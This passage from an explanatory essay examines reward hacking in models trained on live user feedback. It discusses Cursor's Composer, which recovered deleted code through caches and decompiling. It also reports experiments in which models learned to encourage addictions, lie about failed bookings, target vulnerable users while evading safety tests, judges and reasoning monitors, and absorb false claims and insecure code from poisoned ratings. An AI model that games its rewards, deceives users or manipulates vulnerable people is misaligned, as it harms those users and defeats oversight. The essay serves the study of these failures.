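Cursor argues that training on live users increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and object when the agent doesn't help. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture that.

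The two published hacks only partly support Cursor's argument. Real users were receiving the broken calls and needless questions while training made both more common. Many were presumably annoyed, but the reward didn't count their annoyance properly, so engineers had to correct the reward. Live use gave the engineers signs to investigate, such as the falling edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues reasonably compare each hack to a bug report. But users have to put up with the faults in the meantime, because the faulty model is already working on their code.

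Engineers can also catch hacking in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a model from May 2026, describes tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model must rebuild it. Automatic tests score the result. In one case, the model found a leftover cache of type information and recovered the definition line of a deleted function from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor discovered both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents, without a complaint from any user. Live requests have an advantage here because when someone asks for a new feature, the project doesn't already contain the finished answer.

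Cursor's argument is strongest where failure is quick and obvious. If an edit stops a web page from loading, the programmer will probably notice within minutes, then undo the edit or paste in the error message. Most interactions with Composer are short enough for feedback to arrive within an hour of an edit.

An edit whose fault takes longer to appear can still earn a good score. Suppose a shop's website crashes whenever a card payment fails, and Composer stops the crash by making the program ignore the failure. The programmer sees that the page now works and keeps the edit. Three months later, the accountant finds orders that nobody paid for. By then, Cursor has already counted the edit as a success and released hundreds of new versions of Composer.

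Programmers also keep code they know is imperfect. A programmer may notice that an edit copies 40 lines instead of reusing an existing function, but leave it because the program works and there is a deadline. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effects on software projects, cites research in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written with Claude Code. It points out that a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether quality holds up or problems accumulate over months.

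Cursor found that, over four weeks, its most engaged 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens. These users differed most clearly from others in running agent chats in parallel. If the reward counts every interaction equally, they have the most influence over training, yet they may have the least time to check each response because they divide their attention among several agents. OpenAI capped each customer's contribution to InstructGPT at 200 prompts, and a similar cap would help here.

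### A surviving edit and a thumbs-up

When Cursor tests changes to its agent, it tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code that is still in the user's project after fixed periods. It also has a language model read users' replies to the agent. Moving on to another feature counts as a good sign, and pasting an error report counts as a bad one.

An edit that a programmer keeps is usually better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. A rating has no consequences for the person who gives it, but someone who keeps bad code has to work with it, and praise for their design won't make it run. Every user who receives an edit either keeps it or doesn't, so the signal also covers the many people who never rate anything. The two signals can still fail in different ways, as these hypothetical cases show.

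| What happens | Likely rating, if any | Does the edit survive? | Is the code good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code fails on its first run | Thumbs-down | No | No |
| The code works, but the reply bluntly criticises the user's design | Thumbs-down | Yes | Yes |
| The code works but lets strangers read private files | Thumbs-up | Yes | No |
| The user abandons the project the next day | None | Yes | Unknown |
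| The code works, but the company drops the feature | Thumbs-up | No | Yes |

Tracking whether code survives corrects the rating in the second case but not in the third, where the fault is hidden. It also introduces errors, because people delete good code and leave bad code in abandoned projects. Many of these errors should average out over millions of edits, but hidden faults don't, because training can make them more common.

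Dissatisfied follow-ups are closer to ordinary approval. An agent can reduce them by writing better code, but also by sounding more confident or agreeing to a poor plan. Composer's A/B test is more convincing because dissatisfied follow-ups fell while more edits survived. A soothing tone alone probably wouldn't keep broken code in a project, though an agent that hid its mistakes well could improve both numbers.

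Automatic tests avoid the problem of tone but have other gaps. According to ZenML, a software company that summarised a discussion among Cursor's researchers, a model can pass tests without solving the problem, and tests don't measure whether code is elegant. Combining tests with programmers' responses is safer than relying on either, because a programmer might reject code with either flaw, and a good test might catch a fault that the programmer would miss.

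### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before returning to the user. Feedback would then be rarer, but they think it would be clearer because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should discourage tricks such as endless clarifying questions, which leave the task undone.

Longer tasks make on-policy training harder. If Cursor still released a version every five hours, a six-hour task would finish after a newer version had replaced the one that started it. Cursor would have to slow its releases or train on data from older versions. A single final reward would also have to cover hundreds of decisions, and Cursor notes that one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback on specific mistakes, using a form of self-distillation, which Kleine Buening and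 colleagues applied to users' follow-up messages. Cursor writes a hint itself, such as a list of the available tools, and inserts it at the point of the mistake, so the user's approval doesn't determine which behaviour the hint favours.

The user of a long-running agent also sees less of the work. A user can read every line of a three-line fix, but will probably start with the agent's own summary after it has changed 4,000 lines. This makes a misleading summary more likely to gain approval, and in the most serious case the agent could gain approval by lying about a failed task. If rewards covered several days of work with the same user, training could also favour an agent that got that user into the habit of approving changes without reading them. Cursor hasn't reported either behaviour, and its feedback periods have so far been too short for Composer to gain much from the second.

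### Models for one organization

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. A bank and a game studio write different software and follow different conventions. A model trained on the responses of one company's programmers could learn their habits without anyone listing them, but it could also learn which mistakes they tend to miss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of programmers making up 5% of users accepts a risky shortcut 90% of the time, while everyone else accepts it 10% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is 14%, below the 25% threshold in the Tab example, so training on all users discourages the shortcut. Training a separate model only on that group encourages it, because the group's acceptance rate is 90%. A general model might also learn to suggest the shortcut only to that group if it could recognise the group from its code, but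 the separate model wouldn't need to make that distinction.

A smaller group also supplies less data, which is a problem for a method that needs large batches. An organization can partly compensate by choosing better signals. A bank could count an edit as successful only after it has passed a security review and run for a month without causing an incident. This reward would arrive more slowly than a programmer's reaction, but it would be much harder to earn with code that only looked right.

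### How widely companies use the method

Cursor's later reports contain little about live rewards. The Composer 2 technical report describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Cursor added rewards when problems appeared, such as when the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

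In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released a jointly trained model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording programmers' interactions with code and agents, which is content use on a very large scale. The reinforcement learning took place in constructed environments, where engineers specified how to verify a solution. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning for a later model, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions rewards from live users. Cursor may have continued using such rewards without saying so, but the published accounts suggest that most of the reinforcement learning used simulated tasks.

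Few other companies have described anything as fast. Jackson and colleagues called their approach to Tab unusual because most developers trained on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid raters and released a model every few months. OpenAI has continuously trained the router in ChatGPT on users' choices, though the router only selects which model answers. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* reproduces the Tab method with Continue, a coding assistant that RLinf could modify. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else first or 10 seconds pass. Training therefore penalises a difficult suggestion that a programmer accepts after checking it for 11 seconds, and rewards one accepted at a glance.

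## An experiment that trained models on simulated users' approval

Meta counted hearts and Cursor counted surviving edits, but neither reported whether training made a model treat some users worse than others. Williams and colleagues investigated this in November 2024, in what appears to be the first direct test of whether training on user approval teaches a chatbot to manipulate people. They had other language models play the users, because repeatedly releasing such a model to real users would have been expensive and, given the topics, ethically doubtful.

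### The training loop

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so none had to repeat within a training run and the model couldn't succeed by memorising replies. In each round, the model talked to thousands of simulated users. Another model took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.

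They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings instead of pairs of replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe the method as minimising the average of

1 − σ(sβ[log(new(y|x)/old(y|x)) − z]),

where s is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. Replies that users liked become more likely, and replies they disliked become less likely. The updated model then talked to new users, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

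Williams and colleagues had first tried fine-tuning the model on only the conversations with the highest approval ratings. This gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### What the model learned in four settings

| Setting | Topics | Replies per conversation | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12 | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
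| Bookings | 4 | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or discourage it |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 2 | Later replies to users who had taken a risk and enjoyed it | To play down the risk |
| Politics | 4 | 1 | Agreement with the user's views | To endorse even extreme views |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, apart from some bad advice about what users should do and a tendency to agree with them about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one variant of the therapy setting, the model eventually gave only harmful replies on the most dangerous topics to the users who rewarded them.

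In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay clean after an overdose wondered about taking heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it a great idea. In another conversation, it suggested that a transplant patient who was tired of side effects could take a break from the medicine that prevents organ rejection. In the booking setting, the reservation system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model told one couple it had reserved their anniversary table. With other users, it avoided the subject by asking for more details, or asked whether they really wanted to make the trip.

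The model raised its reward in the therapy and political conversations by telling users what they already wanted to hear, and in the booking conversations by exploiting what they couldn't see. Only the advice setting rewarded the model for changing what a user did. Its simulated users were undecided, and those who took the risk had a good time and rated the next reply more highly. A first reply that persuaded a user to take the risk could therefore earn its reward one step later, much as converting Bob did.

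Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because they think it suits deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. The experiment wasn't designed to produce such changes, since each simulated user had only one short conversation.

### Targeting 2% of users

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is implausible for therapy, because many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement in a habit they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings only to replies that supported the harmful choice, while the others did not reward such support. The model also received notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the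 chatbot, and the others as independent.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, reports that the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the model treated those users.

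Williams and colleagues showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both versions had the same message and history, and differed only in the character traits in the notes. In the version where Mateo was willing to examine his anger, the model praised him and asked what lay behind his need for control. In the version where he thought the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout at them more often.

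Training for the highest average rating favours this split, as in the earlier share-trading example. Some invented ratings show how little the average needs to change.

| Model's behaviour | Rating from the gameable 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Harmful to everyone | 10 | 2 | 2.16 |
| Harmful only to the gameable users | 10 | 8 | 8.04 |

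The third model's average rating is only 0.14 points higher than the first's, but ratings from the other 98% of users don't fall, because those users receive the same replies as before. A company that looked only at the average rating would see a small improvement.

The earlier formula for penalised reinforcement learning also explains why the size of the minority matters so little. It has a separate solution for each x, which here is everything the model reads before it replies, including the notes about the user, and that solution doesn't depend on how many users share the same x. With perfect training, the model would treat a gameable user the same way whether such users made up 2% or 50% of the population.

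Real training needs enough examples to find that answer. The LessWrong summary argues that the number of examples therefore matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city. If a service collected 10 million rated conversations and 0.1% came from gameable users, it would have 10,000 examples.

Keeping only the extreme ratings may also have increased the minority's influence. The published algorithm ranks all the conversations in a round together and keeps the top 6.25%. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples. Something similar could happen on a real service if people mostly rate responses when they feel strongly.

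### Recognising the minority

The 2% result depends on the model being able to tell the groups apart, and the notes made that easy. The researchers worried that the result depended too heavily on the word "gullible", so they tried other clues in a population where half the users were gameable.

In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. Other versions had no notes, so the model had to judge from the user's messages. When the difference was subtle or absent at the start, a second turn helped the model tell which kind of user it was talking to. It still made mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations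 with other users.

Those results would probably be weaker if only a small minority of users were gameable. With the ratings in the table, a harmful reply gains 7 points if the user is gameable and loses 6 if not, so it raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 6/13, or 46%. If half the users are gameable, almost any hint is enough. If only 2% are, a clue must be about 42 times as common among gameable users as among others before acting on it raises the expected rating. The experiments with subtle clues therefore don't show that a model could pick out 2% of users from faint hints.

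A commercial chatbot may have much stronger clues about its users. The researchers used the notes partly as a stand-in for what a model could learn about someone over a very long conversation. For example, a person who has mentioned a gambling debt in several chats, each time asking for reassurance about the next bet, is easy to distinguish from most other users.

### Adding safety data and filtering with a judge

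Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets, including the comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers, into each round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but didn't solve the problem, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

One likely reason is that the added examples concerned other situations. The model learned from them to behave well in ordinary conversations, and this didn't conflict with learning from user ratings to encourage a drinker whose profile included a request for encouragement.

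The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They varied its instructions, had it score harm on a five-point scale, and in one version used the rejected replies as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case, and the gains from the better ideas didn't add up when combined.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but was unsure about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying. A user would eventually discover that a booking had failed, but might never realise that this advice was a way to avoid mentioning an error. The judge's input included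 the error, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception, but it still missed many of these replies.

Filtering failed differently in therapy and politics, where the judge recognised most of the harmful replies. The model still became harmful, although it trained only on conversations that the judge had passed or considered borderline. Suppose the judge rejects "have a drink" but passes both "one drink may not hurt" and "please talk to your doctor". If the user rates "one drink may not hurt" higher, training makes the model more permissive, and it may go on to give replies that the judge would have rejected. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively in their summary. If it is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because the differences between harmless-looking examples can also teach a model to do harm.

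### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers then gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's suggested answer affects accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures whether feedback on a piece of work changes when the user expresses an opinion of it or claims to have written it. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

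| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

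The tests detected some of the harm. Two scores rose for both the therapy model trained only on gameable users and the politics model. But the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original, and the one trained with added safety data looked much safer although it still encouraged harmful habits. A company that relied on these scores might conclude that the safety data had worked.

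The tests failed for the model that targeted 2% of users because the test questions don't resemble the conversations in which it behaves badly. Its bad behaviour is like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, except that nobody planted it. A reader of the LessWrong summary suggested testing a model with the stored profiles of real users. One of the researchers replied that this would probably catch some harmful behaviour but not all of it.

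Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't reliably expose it either. The researchers asked a therapy model to write out its reasons before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the notes recorded that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the man asking about it, and the model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. It rarely stated an intention to exploit anyone, so a monitor looking for such statements would have found little. The written reasons are weak evidence of what caused the replies, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer and the prompt was worded to push very hard for motives.

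Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It recorded both the manipulative tactics a model used and the changes in participants' beliefs and decisions, some of which had real stakes. Such a study would be much more likely than earlier tests to reveal a model that manipulates everyone. A model that targets 2% of people would be harder to catch, because a random sample of 1,000 participants would include only about 20 of them. The model would also need to see whatever identifies those people in order to target them.

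### How far the results apply to real users

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation were unrealistic. The booking system failed every time, and dangerous choices consistently turned out well. The small Llama model was so unconvincing as a user in the advice setting that the researchers replaced it with GPT-4o-mini. Simulated users also rated every reply, whereas real users rate very few.

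The researchers reply that their argument doesn't require most users to reward harmful replies. If a small minority does, a model can learn through training to identify and target them. This is a good answer to the objection that ordinary people wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. It is less convincing for the advice setting, where the model would have to predict which users will enjoy taking a risk. The researchers say its ability to do so depends on how predictable such experiences are.

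The reply also doesn't address how consistent the simulated minority was. Gameable users rewarded support for the harmful choice every time, whereas a real person trying to stop drinking may appreciate permission to drink on Friday and an honest warning on Sunday. If permission still earns more approval on average, training still favors it, but less strongly, and other rewards can more easily outweigh the effect. The experiment had no other rewards, unlike Meta's experiment with hearts.

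The choice of model seems to matter less. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, problematic behaviour also rose significantly. All of them are small by current standards. A larger model might recognise vulnerable users more accurately, but its safety training might also be harder to undo, so the experiment gives little idea of how often such behaviour would occur in a commercial system.

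Real services provide some circumstantial evidence. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They cite the company behind Chai, whose experiments with engagement rewards Irvine and colleagues described, and an interview with the head of the companion app Replika. But companion apps also attract lonely people and encourage intimate conversations, which could explain the pattern even if training had no effect.

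Simulated users are now a common research tool, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds them promising for training. They are well suited to showing that a mechanism can operate. To estimate how often it does, a company would have to compare models it had trained with and without user approval as a reward, and look separately at users who might be vulnerable.

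### Longer conversations remain untested

The theory of influence incentives predicts that manipulation becomes more rewarding over longer horizons. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. The result doesn't support the prediction, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

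Ten turns may also be too short to reveal some effects on users. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists effects that grow with extended use or appear only after it, including emotional dependence, loss of skills and gradual changes in a person's goals and values. A simulated user who exists for a single conversation can't develop any of them.

Logs from real users suggest what a longer-term reward might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chatbot conversations of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. False claims by a chatbot about its own sentience also preceded longer conversations. These messages may not have caused the extra length,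 since people who already want a long, intimate conversation may invite them. A reward for conversation length would still reinforce the chatbot's romantic messages and claims of sentience, because training reinforces whatever precedes a high score.

*Position* (2026) argues that current training rewards whatever feels supportive in the moment, because companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. The experiment couldn't test whether users' later regret would correct this, because it didn't simulate the later consequences for users such as the chef who received encouragement to take heroin.

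### Later evidence that models adapt to who is asking

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues tested a milder kind of targeting in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). They also used simulated ratings, but derived them from Democrats' and Republicans' answers to real opinion surveys. They trained models on an equal mixture of the two groups' preferences, and each example stated the user's party. They then asked the models new questions, changing only the stated party.

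Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of the questions, and the differences tended to match each party's views. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed only 3–4% of its answers, with almost no political pattern. The researchers trained each model once and call the test exploratory. The test supports the finding that a model can learn to give each group answers that group approves of, but the difference between the two models shows that this doesn't always happen.

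In their main experiment, the researchers trained pairs of copies of the same model, one on ratings from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on ratings from a 90% Republican audience. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies chose different answers 41% of the time for Qwen, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral. Some of this difference may be chance variation between training runs, but in all 15 pairs the copy with the Democratic audience leaned further towards Democratic answers on average.

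This could matter commercially because people choose chatbots partly based on their politics. In an earlier study that Törnberg and colleagues cite, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers. If each company trains on the approval of its own users, its model may move towards their views and attract more people who share them.

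Pooling feedback from both groups largely kept the copies from diverging. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, disagreement fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 3.8% when both copies learned from the whole population. But a single model trained on pooled feedback can still treat users differently. The therapy model learned from all users' ratings and still targeted 2% of users, because it could distinguish between them.

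### Users who manipulate the ratings

So far, the people at risk have been the ones giving feedback, but a user can also rate replies strategically to change what a model tells other people. Hillel and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could do this with only prompts and ratings. Their attacker prompted a model so that it sometimes produced a planted statement, and approved only the replies that contained it. The researchers then trained on these ratings together with ordinary feedback, mostly using Zephyr-7B, a small open model.

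The attack worked well when the model had to choose between two answers. When a tenth of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, the share of answers endorsing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities wouldn't have revealed the problem.

When the model wrote its own answers, they usually reflected what it had learned before the attack. Even when half of the 10,000 examples came from the attacker, planted claims appeared in only 16% of replies. Insecure code was much easier to plant. After the attack, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks disabled a standard security check. The model could already write such code, and the researchers suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than teaching a new fact.

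A large majority of honest ratings did not stop an attacker from influencing the model. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose planted financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The absolute number of malicious examples mattered more than their share, as the LessWrong summary suggested for gameable users. In both cases, ordinary users' ratings concern other subjects, so they do little to correct what one person teaches the model about a subject nobody else is discussing.

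The experiment used small open models, and commercial services may have defences that the researchers couldn't test. The training method also seems to matter. With direct preference optimization instead of KTO, planted claims appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but these figures are much lower than those for KTO.

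Limiting each user's contribution would help, though OpenAI's old cap of 200 prompts per customer would have let through the 100 examples that were enough here. A company could also estimate how reliable each person's ratings are. *Users as Annotators* proposes doing this with a statistical model that infers how attentively each user chooses between replies. But an attacker who always approves the planted reply could still look very attentive, and so could a vulnerable person who sincerely prefers harmful advice.
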